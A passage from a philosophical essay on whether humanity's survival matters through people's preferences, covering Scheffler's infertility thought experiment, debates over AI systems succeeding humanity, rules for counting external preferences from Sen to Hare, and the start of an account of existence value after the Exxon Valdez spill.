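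If the infertility is kept secret, people might also suffer a larger loss than a disappointed hope without knowing it. Scheffler suspects that many activities are worth less if humanity is about to end, whether or not anyone knows it. He imagines a historian who plans to write about Bulgarian military history but loses faith in the project when he learns that nobody can have children. The historian may be mistaken, or he may have discovered that his work was valuable partly because of its place in a continuing human history. If he is right, his book is also worth less in the version where the infertility is secret, and he spends years on it without finding out.

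In Timmerman's counterexample, Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it afterwards. If she learns of the infertility halfway through carving, the same people will still enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman sees no reason for her to value it less. He admits that other people's intuitions may differ. The answer probably varies with the activity, since a pandemic warning system becomes useless when there are no people left to warn, while the sculpture was only meant to last one night.

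### Living well at the end

Timmerman goes further and argues that the lack of successors needn't make most people's lives worse overall. Most people choose careers and hobbies that mainly affect people who already exist, and those whose projects depend on the future could find others that are about as meaningful. He compares them to the Griswolds, a family who study art for years to prepare for a trip to the Louvre, only for the museum to burn down the night before their first visit. They are right to be upset, even if the rest of their holiday in France turns out just as well. Similarly, a teacher or would-be parent could have good reason to mourn the loss of future generations without having a worse life overall.

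This is a good answer to the fear that life in the infertile world would be worthless, but it matters less for a wish like Joan's. A cancer researcher can become a nurse, but if Joan takes up gardening, her hope that there would be people in 2500 will still be unfulfilled, even if she is very happy. Timmerman could reply that the gardening makes up for it. On a preference theory, that would mean her gains outweighed her loss, but the loss would still count in favor of humanity's survival.

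Johnston thinks the conjecture goes wrong earlier, by making the value of our lives depend too much on what comes later. Suppose people could live worthwhile lives only if later people did too. Humanity will end sometime, so the last generation wouldn't have worthwhile lives. Then neither would their parents or grandparents, and so on back to the first generation. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors relies on the next for its returns. He thinks eating, dancing, conversation and bringing up children give people a joy that needs no later generation to justify it.

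The argument works against the claim that a life has no value without valuable lives after it, but Scheffler doesn't need a claim that strong. He says that many activities would come to matter less, and he allows that people can live perfectly well knowing that humanity won't last for ever. If having no successors made the last generation's lives a third less valuable, those lives would still be worth living, so their parents would have had successors with worthwhile lives.

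Johnston also doubts that the infertile world shows that strangers matter more to us than the people we love. We love our friends knowing that they are mortal, so we have already partly accepted their deaths, whereas we don't think of humanity as having a natural span. He proposes a fairer comparison, in which everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can save them, but a doomsday device will then wipe out humanity after they have lived out their normal lives. Even this isn't quite fair, because humanity so greatly outnumbers your friends, and Johnston isn't sure how he would choose if the numbers were more equal. Scheffler can reply that he claimed only that, in one respect, we depend more on humanity's survival to keep us going. But an individualist needs to know how much people want humanity to survive, and their dependence on its survival doesn't settle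 that.

People may also want humanity to end well. We don't usually think it a tragedy when someone dies at ninety-five, at peace and among friends. Johnston imagines that the last people might feel joyful gratitude for all the good there has been in human lives, as some dying people do. If Joan wanted humanity to end gracefully, whenever that happened, a kind and well-organized last generation could fulfil her wish.

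Most people who hope for a good death want a long life first, though, and would take little comfort in a graceful death at thirty. They probably feel much the same about humanity. Scheffler believes we want it to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after we die, though he isn't sure we have a reason for choosing that length. Someone who explains the badness of extinction by people's preferences doesn't need them to have a reason, but she needs to know roughly how long they want humanity to last. An orderly end around 2300 would disappoint Joan, who hoped for 2500, but not a neighbour who only wanted humanity to last through his great-grandchildren's lives.

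## Refusing AI successors as a matter of preference

In the infertile world, nobody comes after humans. Some people who work on AI instead imagine AI succession, in which humanity ends but AI systems take over civilization and carry it on. Not everyone dreads this. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, which the journalist Sigal Samuel attended in New York in September 2025. A researcher from a major AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived. He said AI systems have learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

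Most people would not be satisfied with AI successors. An individualist can say that this is because they prefer human successors, and AI succession would frustrate that preference. But if they prefer human successors because they think humanity is valuable in itself, the individualist seems to be relying on the holist's view after all.

### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that people will one day be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without human failings such as cruelty and ageing. Most of us think it would be wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, even if our choice also changed which people would exist. Shiller sees no good way to accept this while denying that we should make future generations much better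 off when it would require comparatively little sacrifice from us. He concludes that if artificial minds could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources, the decent thing would be to let humanity die out and leave the resources to them. He doesn't want anyone killed or coerced. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

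Shiller recognises that people would like there always to be humans, but he finds no "weighty justification" for this preference and compares it to biases in favour of one's own race or sex. His argument requires the harm to us to be comparatively small, and the harm he considers is the anguish and loneliness of the last generation. On a preference theory, humanity's end would also harm everyone who had wanted it to last, however comfortable the process was. Shiller could answer that a lasting utopia would outweigh even that harm. He could also say that a preference nobody can justify shouldn't count, but that claim is much more controversial.

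The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton thinks AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that no one governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He asks people to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe", from which the arrival of designed minds is a great event like the formation of stars or the beginning of life. In *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at UCLA, he said we should embrace this succession with courage and pride.

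People can prefer that succession not happen even if it is inevitable. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes someone at a big AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and sees no way to stop it. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome.

### A preference for one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes AI succession without claiming that humans have more value than AI systems could have. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required a biological human body. She just prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't want her relatives killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

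Her preference allows for much change. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and approved of the next, as when our ape ancestors evolved into humans. But she objects to replacement, even by better beings. An example would be if chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilized the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. She might accept a very fast computer simulation of her family and its evolving descendants, provided that everyone in it really lived.

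She seems to care mainly about descent and less about keeping the human body as it is. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides how many people in the technology industry reject AI successors but still want posthumans, meaning transformed versions of people, to displace our species. Panickssery might welcome some of those futures and refuse others, depending on how gradual the change was. So two people who refuse AI successors may want quite different futures.

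### The dilemma

The objection to the individualist is easiest to judge as a dilemma.

1. People want humanity to continue because they judge that it is valuable for its own sake.
2. If they are right, humanity has the value that holists say it has. That value already explains why its end would be bad, and the preference adds little.
3. If they are wrong, the preference rests on a mistake and would not survive correction.
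4. Either way, the preference can't do the work the individualist needs from it.

Frick thinks people are right to refuse AI successors. He distinguishes humanity's final value from another reason to ensure its survival, that more happy people would get to live. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups him with G. A. Cohen, who emphasized conserving existing things of value. Someone who loves an old cathedral doesn't agree to demolish it just because an architect could build a finer one. If humanity is valuable in this way, the possibility of artificial minds having better lives isn't enough reason to replace it.

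Scheffler meant his infertile world thought experiment to show that people want humanity to survive for its own sake. He also thinks that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. If so, anyone who values what humans have made and done has a reason to want humanity to go on.

Neither argument clearly excludes AI successors. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings with some human-like qualities could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing the "collective afterlife" that Scheffler says we need. A historian might be content to know that an AI system would read her book. Finneron-Burns points out that Frick doesn't settle what "the survival of humanity" means. If humanity is valuable for its art, science and moral life, and AI systems continued all three, a holist might decide that most of what mattered had survived.

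This weakens the second step. Even if humanity has the value Frick describes, that value may not determine whether our successors should be human, whereas Panickssery's preference does. An individualist could agree with the holist about extinction and still need preferences to explain what is wrong with replacement. But she would no longer be much of an individualist, so she has a stronger motive to answer the dilemma another way.

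### Attachment without a judgement

Panickssery's essay suggests denying the first step. Parents don't usually compare their baby with others and decide to love it because it is the best. If wanting humanity to continue is like parental love, it doesn't require a prior judgement about humanity's value, so there is no mistaken judgement to correct. Panickssery's own case is also some evidence against the third step, since she already concedes that she couldn't justify giving humans a special value and still wants them to continue.

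One reader of Panickssery's essay wasn't satisfied with an appeal to biology. The reader also has a hardwired preference, for defeating and hurting opponents, but works hard to suppress it. A person can have a drive without endorsing it. If Panickssery endorses her attachment because she thinks her kind is worth preserving, she has made the judgement she was trying to avoid.

She could instead endorse it because it fits with everything else she wants. Another reader defended her this way, distinguishing drives that undermine our other aims from those that don't. People can apply that test without taking a view about humanity's value, but they will get different results. The first reader also wants there to be joy and diverse kinds of thought, whoever has them, and thinks a strong preference for humans could get in the way.

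A critic might say that evolution explains the attachment, so the attachment tells us nothing about what is worth preserving. But the opposing view has an equally unflattering explanation. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, ideas that present humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable spread because they relieve the pain of thinking about AI progress and its dangers. Such explanations are a problem for people who claim to have discovered that one species is more valuable than another, but less so for Panickssery, who only reports what she wants.

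A mere attachment gives no reason to anyone who lacks it. Panickssery accepts this, and says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She expects people to agree with her about humanity only because most of them happen to share her attachment. Handfield similarly argues in *A good exit* that the strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial ones. They come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations, which other generations won't share.

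Handfield adds that an impartial observer with even a little benevolence would also want those people's projects to flourish. This is a useful reply to Sutton, because someone who took the universe's point of view and cared about its inhabitants would give some weight to the wishes of people who badly want human descendants. But this observer would also give weight to the artificial minds' interests, and there might be far more of those minds.

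Attachment to our own kind also seems unlikely to explain everything people want. Patel reminded Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to a generation of them. Someone who would rather be succeeded by decent AI systems than by cruel humans must be judging what makes a future good, and the dilemma applies to that judgement. Shiller's comparison with racial bias also raises the question of whether an individualist should remove prejudiced preferences before adding up the rest.

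### Valuable to whom?

Samuel rejects an assumption behind the second and third steps, that the judgement must be simply right or simply wrong. When successionists say that a more valuable species could take our place, she asks who it would be more valuable to. She writes that value doesn't come from "some cosmic vantage point", because it is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". If so, Ruth could be right that humanity is valuable, just as she could be right that the station is nearby when it is near her but far from someone else.

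This is appealing, but "valuable to Ruth" could mean several things. If it means that Ruth cares about humanity, this is the reply from attachment again and has the same drawback. If it means that humanity's survival is good for her, it faces the same problem as the recovery of Parfit's stranger. It could also mean that Ruth has a reason to care about humanity because she is human, whether or not she does care. Even a person who had stopped caring would then have some reason to want humanity to survive. But that reason would no longer come from anyone's preferences, and the view would be a kind of holism that applied only to humans.

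Samuel's view also limits how she can criticize her opponents. Dan Faggella, who organized the symposium, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it. If all value is value to someone, Samuel can't tell him that he has misjudged humanity's importance to the universe. She can say that he has no cosmic authority either, and that most people value something else. The argument then depends on how many people want each outcome and how strongly, which is what an individualist would add up.

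AI successors might also be valuable to themselves if they are conscious. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a proposal to prepare AI successors as insurance against human extinction, gives reasons to doubt that unconscious ones would be. Few of us would want to live extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we wrote great novels in that state, and in a world of such beings nobody could appreciate the novels. On Samuel's view, it would be hard to say that anything in that world was valuable to anyone. Since the flame would have gone out, Faggella should dislike that world too.

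### Honouring a wish one thinks mistaken

The individualist could also accept that the preference rests on a mistake but argue that it still deserves weight. Suppose a dying woman asks her daughter to have a mass said for her soul. The daughter doesn't believe in God or souls, but she arranges the mass anyway. She would be shocked if her brother suggested saving the money on the ground that their mother was wrong about God.

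Not every mistaken wish deserves this. Bernard Williams described a man who wants to mix what he thinks is gin with tonic and drink it, when the bottle actually contains petrol. Letting him drink it would not respect him, because he really wants a gin and tonic and would be grateful for the correction. The mother's faith is much more central to her life, and she has kept it despite hearing her daughter's doubts. Ruth's belief that humanity matters in itself could be like the mother's faith. Philosophers who know the arguments also still disagree about that belief, so the individualist should not be too confident that Ruth is the one who is mistaken.

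Whether the mass fulfils the mother's wish depends on why she wanted it. If she wanted it only because it would help her soul, then in her daughter's view the wish was conditional on something false, and McDaniel and Bradley would call it cancelled. But she may have wanted it anyway, because it is how her family has always buried its dead. We can similarly ask whether Joan would still want humanity to last if she became convinced that it had no value of its own. Panickssery's answer is roughly yes. If Joan says no, an individualist who thinks humanity has no such value can't easily count her wish as one that extinction would frustrate.

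The mother's wish was also about her own funeral, and people generally think she should have a say in that. The man who died in 1500 wanting his descendants to persecute heretics had religious convictions that were just as central to his life. A wish about who inherits the Earth concerns other people at least as much as his did. Successionists also have deep convictions. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, calls the movement a "meta-religion" about faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence, according to Vox. If we honour deep aims whether or not they rest on a mistake, we have to honour Verdon's too.

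### Counting a judgement as a want

The philosopher Mark Sagoff would say that the individualist has misunderstood many of the preferences she is counting. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he recalls asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had been there or wanted to go while it was undeveloped, and many more said they would visit the resort. Yet nearly all thought it would be wrong to build it. They wanted somewhere to ski as consumers, but judged as citizens that the valley should stay as it was.

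Sagoff thinks economists make a category mistake when they ask how much people would pay to have such a judgement prevail and then add up the answers. This would be like settling a trial by asking how much each juror would pay for a conviction. We can weigh wants against each other by their strength, but people give reasons for their judgements, so the proper response is to consider whether those reasons are good.

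When Ruth says that humans should run their own civilization, she may be stating an opinion, as Sagoff's students did about the valley. Her weight of 3 would then measure how strongly she holds that opinion, not how much she stands to lose. Panickssery is unusual in presenting her opposition so plainly as a want. Shiller, by contrast, argues about what we ought to do, and he could believe his conclusion even if he personally hated the thought of a world without humans.

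Individualists can take account of people's judgements, without treating them as measures of welfare, by giving each person a vote. Among Ruth, Owen and Karl, human direction would win by two votes to one. But Ruth's vote would count for no more than Owen's, although she cares three times as much. A vote also settles only what they should do, so if they voted for AI succession, that wouldn't show that nothing bad had happened.

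Ignoring the distinction can lead people to count the same concern twice. In Irena's town of 100,000, wishes for humanity to last had a total weight of 180,070. Suppose each parent's weight of 3 consists of 2 for wanting their own descendants to have a future and 1 for judging that humanity matters in itself. For Irena and the nine others like her, the weight of 8 consists of 5 for wanting their work to succeed and 3 for the same judgement. Everyone else's weight of 1 comes entirely from that judgement.

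| Residents | Number | Weight from wants | Weight from judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave their careers | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Parents | 40,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Everyone else | 59,990 | 0 | 59,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 80,050 | 100,020 |

Suppose a holist thinks humanity's survival is worth 500,000 in itself and adds the townspeople's preferences to get 680,070. The 100,020 that comes from their judgements is an estimate of the value he has already included. Adding it is like concluding that a room is at 60 degrees because three thermometers each show 20. If he trusts the townspeople, their judgements might lead him to revise the 500,000, but he shouldn't add them to it. He can add the remaining 80,050, because it counts what people would lose in addition to humanity's own value.

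Double counting can also inflate the case for AI succession. If Karl wants AI systems to take over only because he thinks their lives would be wonderful, and the sum already includes those lives, then adding his preference counts them twice.

An individualist who doesn't believe in the holist's 500,000 can't double-count in this way, but she still has to decide what to do with the 100,020. On the respect reading, she might include it as the townspeople's sincere view of what matters. On the welfare reading, she probably has to leave it out, which loses more than half of the total. She would also need to know how people's wishes divide. Researchers can survey people about their reasons, but Joan may not know how much of her hope would remain if she stopped believing that humanity was worth hoping for.

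## Preferences about how other people live

An individualist wants to count Joan's hope that people will exist in 2500, but not the wish of the man who died in 1500 for his descendants to persecute heretics. Ignoring every preference about how other people live would exclude both.

### One copy of a book

Preferences about how other people live cause trouble even in a society of two, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen started from the idea that some things are a person's own business. You should be free to sleep on your belly, he wrote, even if most people are "nosey enough" to feel that you must sleep on your back.

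Two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives each man's ranking of these three outcomes.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

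Lewd and Prude would both rather Prude read the book than Lewd. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's explanation that Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book, and Prude thinks it would do less harm if he read it than if Lewd did.

We can now apply two principles. The first is that each man decides what he himself reads. The second, which economists call the weak Pareto principle, is that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

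1. If Prude reads the book instead of nobody, the only difference is in what Prude does. He would rather not read it, so it is better that nobody does.
2. If Lewd reads the book instead of nobody, the only difference is in what Lewd does. He would rather read it, so it is better that he does.
3. Both men prefer Prude's reading it to Lewd's reading it, so it is better that Prude does.

So it is better if nobody reads the book than if Prude does, better if Prude reads it than if Lewd does, and better if Lewd reads it than if nobody does. Econlib describes the same cycle. Whichever outcome occurs, one of the principles implies that another outcome would be better.

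Sen concluded that the Pareto principle was unacceptable as a universal rule. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) keeps the principle by letting people give up their rights. Prude and Lewd, in Sen's example, could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, which they both prefer to Lewd's reading it. But a man who died in 1500 can't make such an agreement with his descendants.

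One could instead ignore what each man wants the other to do. Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so Lewd reads it and there is no cycle. This approach allows people to have nosy wishes, rather than assuming that they have none. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a similar paradox in Philip Pettit's theory of freedom and doubts that ruling out awkward preferences in advance is an easy escape.

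### The pool and the music room

Ronald Dworkin had a more general argument for ignoring external preferences. Suppose a village of nine people can afford either a swimming pool or a music room. Tess and two others want to swim, and four people want somewhere to play their instruments. Bill and Ada would use neither. If they abstain, the music room wins by four votes to three. But they admire athletes and want the swimmers to have a pool, so the pool wins by five votes to four.

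Dworkin would say this is unfair to the musicians. In a passage Chang quotes, he objects that a person's chances then depend partly on "the respect or affection" that others have for her or her way of life. He calls this a form of double counting. All nine residents had one vote each, but the total includes Tess's swimming twice, once because she wants it and once because Bill wants it for her. The total includes the musicians' playing only once, because nobody else voted for the music room on their behalf.

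The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences would be "undercounting". Bill has one vote like everyone else, and if the village ignores it because of how he used it, he has less say than Tess. Sobel's autonomy principle, which lets people put their share of moral weight wherever they like, supports Hart. Chang also thinks Dworkin's phrase "double counting" begs the question, because it fits Bill's vote only if we have already decided that the vote shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase to summarize his argument, not to make it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) likewise locates the fault in a moral inconsistency and leaves open how that inconsistency would affect the sum.

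Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of what they want, and Jews less, just because of who they are. Utilitarians add up preferences because they think everyone's should count equally, so Dworkin thought they couldn't be neutral about a preference that denies this. Chang answers that utilitarians can consistently reject a political theory and still count the preferences of people who believe it. Dworkin's argument also excludes too much, since it applies to preferences based on any rival theory of justice, including egalitarian ones. Chang still excludes external preferences, because they bring partiality into a method that is supposed to be impartial.

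Double counting is a weak objection to Joan's hope. Bill's wish repeats Tess's, which is already in the total, but if humanity dies out before 2500, the people Joan hopes for never exist, so they have no wishes for hers to repeat. Her hope would count something twice only if the total already included the good lives those people would have had. But someone alive today could still make the musicians' complaint. If a town gave up its hospital to pay for something that would matter only after 2400, a patient might object that she had lost to people with nothing of their own at stake.

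### Excluding some preferences or counting them all

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude fewer preferences than Dworkin did. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He held that our duties to other people come from goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person could never oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Bill's fondness for swimmers would count, but Ada's wish for the pool would not count if she had voted for it because she hated musicians.

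People can also meddle without malice. The man who died in 1500 may have sincerely believed that persecution would save heretics' souls. Harsanyi could exclude his wish in two other ways. He counted only what people would want if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and a better-informed man might not have wanted anyone persecuted. According to Chang, Harsanyi also left out moral preferences and added up only personal ones, including love for family and friends. But leaving out moral preferences would exclude Joan's hope too, if it is really a moral judgement. Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

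The political theorist Robert Goodin distinguishes two points at which a society can stop a bad preference. A constitutional right works at the end of the process, by blocking certain results however many people want them. Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences*, favours a filter at the start, which excludes some preferences entirely. He argues that a state disrespects someone by weighing other people's wish to humiliate her, even if it never acts on that wish.

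Most of Goodin's reasons for laundering preferences come from what people themselves want. If a man wishes he weren't jealous, ignoring his jealousy respects his own view of it. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if others do the same. Prude and Lewd would have no reason to agree to this for the book alone, because Lewd would then read it and both would rather Prude did. They would have reason to agree only if the rule also covered many other choices. Prude might accept it so that Lewd has no say in Prude's churchgoing.

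Goodin also thinks people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. In private life, it makes sense to discount benefits you may not live to enjoy. On mid-century figures, a forty-year-old American's risk of death alone would justify a discount of about 0.4 per cent a year. Yet people vote for public works that will bring little benefit until long after they have died. Goodin's explanation is that voters act on their ethical preferences and set their selfish ones aside. If so, concern for posterity survives laundering, whereas Dworkin's rule would exclude it.

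The philosopher R. M. Hare refused to exclude any preferences. He accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it would cause, it ought to be satisfied, but he dismissed the case as fantastic because no actual Nazi had such an intense desire. Chang replies that the desire needn't be intense if enough people share it. Suppose persecution harms one victim by 1,000 units and benefits each persecutor by 1. Then 1,001 persecutors are enough to justify it. Giving their wishes a hundredth of the normal weight only raises the number to 100,001.

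The blog post *External Preferences* (2009) quotes another answer from Hare. A wise educator who counted every preference "weight for weight" would discourage sadistic ones, because satisfying them gets in the way of satisfying preferences as a whole. This might reduce the number of future persecutors, but it can't change the preferences of people who have already died. If the dead count, Hare has to give full weight to the preferences of the man who died in 1500.

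Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, rejects Dworkin's test and asks whether a preference is autonomous. Some philosophers think this depends on how a person came to have the preference, others on whether it fits the rest of her character and values, or on whether she is responsive to reasons. Valdman argues that the state has a prima facie obligation to help citizens satisfy their autonomous preferences, based on respect for persons rather than on well-being. Joan's hope could therefore qualify even if humanity's survival would not benefit her. But a man's lifelong wish to see heretics persecuted might fit his character just as well. The state could still protect heretics, because other considerations can outweigh a prima facie obligation. The individualist would then need those considerations to explain what is wrong with the wish.

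The rules give very different results for the wishes in Irena's town, where 100,020 of the total weight came from moral judgements, 80,000 from parents' hopes for their descendants and 50 from people's hopes that their work would succeed.

| Rule | The wish that descendants persecute heretics | Weight left for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin: count only personal preferences | Excluded | 50 at most |
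| Harsanyi: exclude malicious and moral preferences | Excluded | 80,050 |
| Goodin: launder on grounds people could accept | Excluded if he would have agreed to mutual tolerance | Up to 180,070 |
| Hare: count everything | Counted | 180,070 |
| Valdman: count autonomous preferences | Counted if autonomous | Whatever part is autonomous |

Goodin comes closest to what the individualist wants, but someone certain that heresy leads to hell might refuse any agreement to tolerate it.

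### Whether any preference is private

Dworkin's rule also needs a clear difference between nosy preferences and the rest. Graham (2000), in *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, denies that there is one. He argues that what matters about an action includes what had to happen to make it possible, as well as its consequences, and that the same is true of preferences. We can explain why nosy preferences should be excluded only by mentioning what happens when people act on them, and every other preference shares some of the features we then object to. For instance, Lewd's wish to read the book involves other people, even though it seems to concern only him, because someone had to print the book and, with only one copy, nobody else can read it while he does.

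*External Preferences* gives the example of a parent who drives the children to school in a large 4×4. A follower of Ayn Rand would call this the parent's own business, while a green socialist would point to the pollution, the traffic and the danger to other people. One can reply that the parent's preference is still personal, because it is about getting the children to school and not about polluting anyone's air. But this doesn't fully answer Graham. We worry about nosy preferences largely because of their effects on people. If Prude's disapproval could never affect what Lewd read, Lewd would hardly need protection from it. A preference about one's own car can affect other people just as much.

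If Graham is right, Joan's hope can still count even though it is about other people. We would have to ask what they would lose if it were satisfied.

### A shared outcome made of private choices

Sen's example suggests another way to distinguish Joan from the man who died in 1500. Prude should decide whether he reads the book because the only difference is in what he does. Likewise, Samuel's daughter should decide whether to have children or replace her eyes with artificial ones, and a heretic should decide what he believes. But humanity's existence in 2500 isn't confined to any one person's life, so nobody has a special claim to decide it, and everyone's wish seems to deserve some weight.

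Goodin warns that it is hard to say what makes a matter private. If a private matter is one that affects nobody else, there are no private matters. If it is one in which people have a right to do as they like, then calling it private can't explain why they have that right.

A private choice can also have serious consequences for other people. *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* describes a young man who wants to leave his traditional community, perhaps an Amish one, although everyone there dearly wants him to stay. The essay gives their wishes no weight, because they are about his life. But suppose that if he leaves, a magical curse will painfully kill everyone who remains. Then their wish not to die is about their own lives, and perhaps he should stay. Joan would have no such claim, because on this view only wishes about one's own life count, and she will be dead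 by 2500.

If wishes about shared outcomes count, a difficulty arises when those outcomes consist of private choices. Suppose the last humans are 500 couples. Each couple would rather have no children, whatever the others do. But they all want humanity to last, so they would much rather every couple had children than none did.

Suppose there are 500 couples and all of them have children. The first couple would rather not, and whether they do is their own business, so it is better if they don't. The same goes for each of the other couples in turn. After 500 such changes, nobody has children and humanity ends. But everyone prefers the original situation to this one, so the original is better by the Pareto principle. This is Sen's cycle again, with 501 steps instead of three.

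Ignoring nosy wishes solved the problem of the book, and little was lost. If we ignore the couples' wishes about one another, we have to say that things turned out as well as they could have, since each couple had the family they wanted. Yet all of them also wanted humanity to last, and they weren't nosy in the way Prude was, because they didn't mind which couples had the children.

It seems better to count their wish in full and use a right to limit what anyone may do about it. The wish could justify free childcare and fertility treatment, or an agreement that each couple will have children if enough others do, but it couldn't justify forcing anyone to become a parent. Goodin prefers to filter preferences at the start because counting a degrading one is already disrespectful, but a wish for humanity to last doesn't degrade anyone. The right needs its own justification, and the natural one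 is that forced parenthood would take away people's control of their lives. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* notes that Feinberg relied on a similar concern for autonomy when he argued against counting moralistic preferences.

The right matters more as the number of people falls. Among eight billion people, hardly anyone's decision about children affects whether humanity survives. If only a handful of couples could still have children, Joan's hope would depend entirely on them. She could reasonably plead with them and offer to help, but if they still refused, they would not have wronged her by frustrating her hope.

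Some couples might have children because they want humanity to last. Dworkin would have ignored even a preference about one's own life if it depended on a moral view about others. Chang thinks this goes too far, because it would imply that we should discourage environmentalists from recycling if we could do so cheaply. He quotes the economist Michael Hanemann's remark that nobody estimating the demand for fish ever excluded Catholics for eating it out of duty. On Chang's view, a couple's wish to have a child for humanity's sake counts in full, but their wish that the neighbours do the same doesn't.

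What exactly a person wants also affects how much their wish demands of others. Suppose people could alter their bodies so much that they were no longer biologically human, and all but 10 million of the world's 8 billion people did so. Joan, who wants there to be humans in 2500, could still get what she wants. Her neighbour, who wants everyone to stay human, would get almost none of what they want, and could have succeeded only by controlling what billions of people did with their own bodies. Joan's wish would require that kind of control only if nobody wanted to stay human.

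### Attachment and prejudice

Wanting there to be humans, and not just people of some kind, is open to Shiller's comparison with racial bias. Panickssery says she prefers her own kind without thinking it more valuable, but a white person could say the same about white people. Chang describes a white man who wishes black people no harm and perhaps enjoys seeing them succeed, but enjoys it more when white people do. Since he isn't malicious, Harsanyi's ban on spite and envy wouldn't exclude his preference.

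Chang discusses legal scholars whose tests would lead to different conclusions about this man. Edwin Baker would exclude external preferences that deny people's equal worth. The man passes that test if he is honest about himself. Paul Brest also objects to selective sympathy, the failure, even if unconscious, to care about a minority as one automatically cares about one's own group, which he thinks violates the Golden Rule. The man fails Brest's test, at least if he acts on his preference when deciding something that affects both groups.

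Joan would probably pass Baker's test. Someone who wanted humanity to last because he thought no other creature's life could matter as much would fail it, unless he was right. Ruth's belief that humanity is valuable in itself is different, because it allows that other things may be equally valuable.

Brest's test depends on whether the partiality disadvantages anyone. Parents may read bedtime stories only to their own children, but a head teacher who saves school places for her nephews is unfair to the other applicants. If the alternative to humanity is an empty planet, Joan's attachment takes nothing from anyone. If another species with lives as rich as ours already lived here and needed the same land, always putting humans first would resemble the head teacher's favouritism. If Joan agreed that members of that species were entitled to prefer their own descendants, her preference would look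 more like attachment than a belief that humans rank higher.

Preferences about beings who will exist only if we create them are harder to judge. A couple who decide against a third child aren't prejudiced against that child. But a town that paid only white couples to have children would be prejudiced, even though the children it failed to encourage would never exist, because it would be treating the black couples who already lived there as inferior. In preferring human descendants, Joan treats no one as inferior in this way as long as there are no members of the other kind. If someone created them, they would have wishes of their own, and her preference might start to harm them.

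## The Exxon Valdez oil spill and the sum of many small preferences

Even if Joan's hope that people will exist in 2500 ought to count, it is weak, and nobody knows exactly how weak. An individualist who relies on such hopes has to measure them and then show that billions of them add up to something important. Economists have tried to do both for people's concern about wild places that most people will never see.

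Someone who never plans to visit a river or bay may still be glad it exists, and economists call its worth to her existence value. According to Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, she may want future generations to enjoy the place or simply feel that people should look after it. Economists often describe existence value as a kind of satisfaction, but they try to measure how much she would give up to keep the place as it is. Existence value is therefore close to the strength of a remote preference.

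The owner of a fishing boat can use the price of fish to show what an oil spill cost him. A woman in Ohio who likes to think of Alaska as unspoilt doesn't show that preference through anything she buys or anywhere she travels, so economists have to ask her what it is worth to her. They use contingent valuation, a survey in which people say how much they would pay for a particular change, or whether they would vote for it at a given price.

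### What households would pay

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez left the shipping lanes to avoid icebergs, hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The same year, a federal court ruled that polluters could owe compensation to people who valued a damaged place without using it. The state of Alaska paid for a survey to estimate this loss, and *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey in detail.

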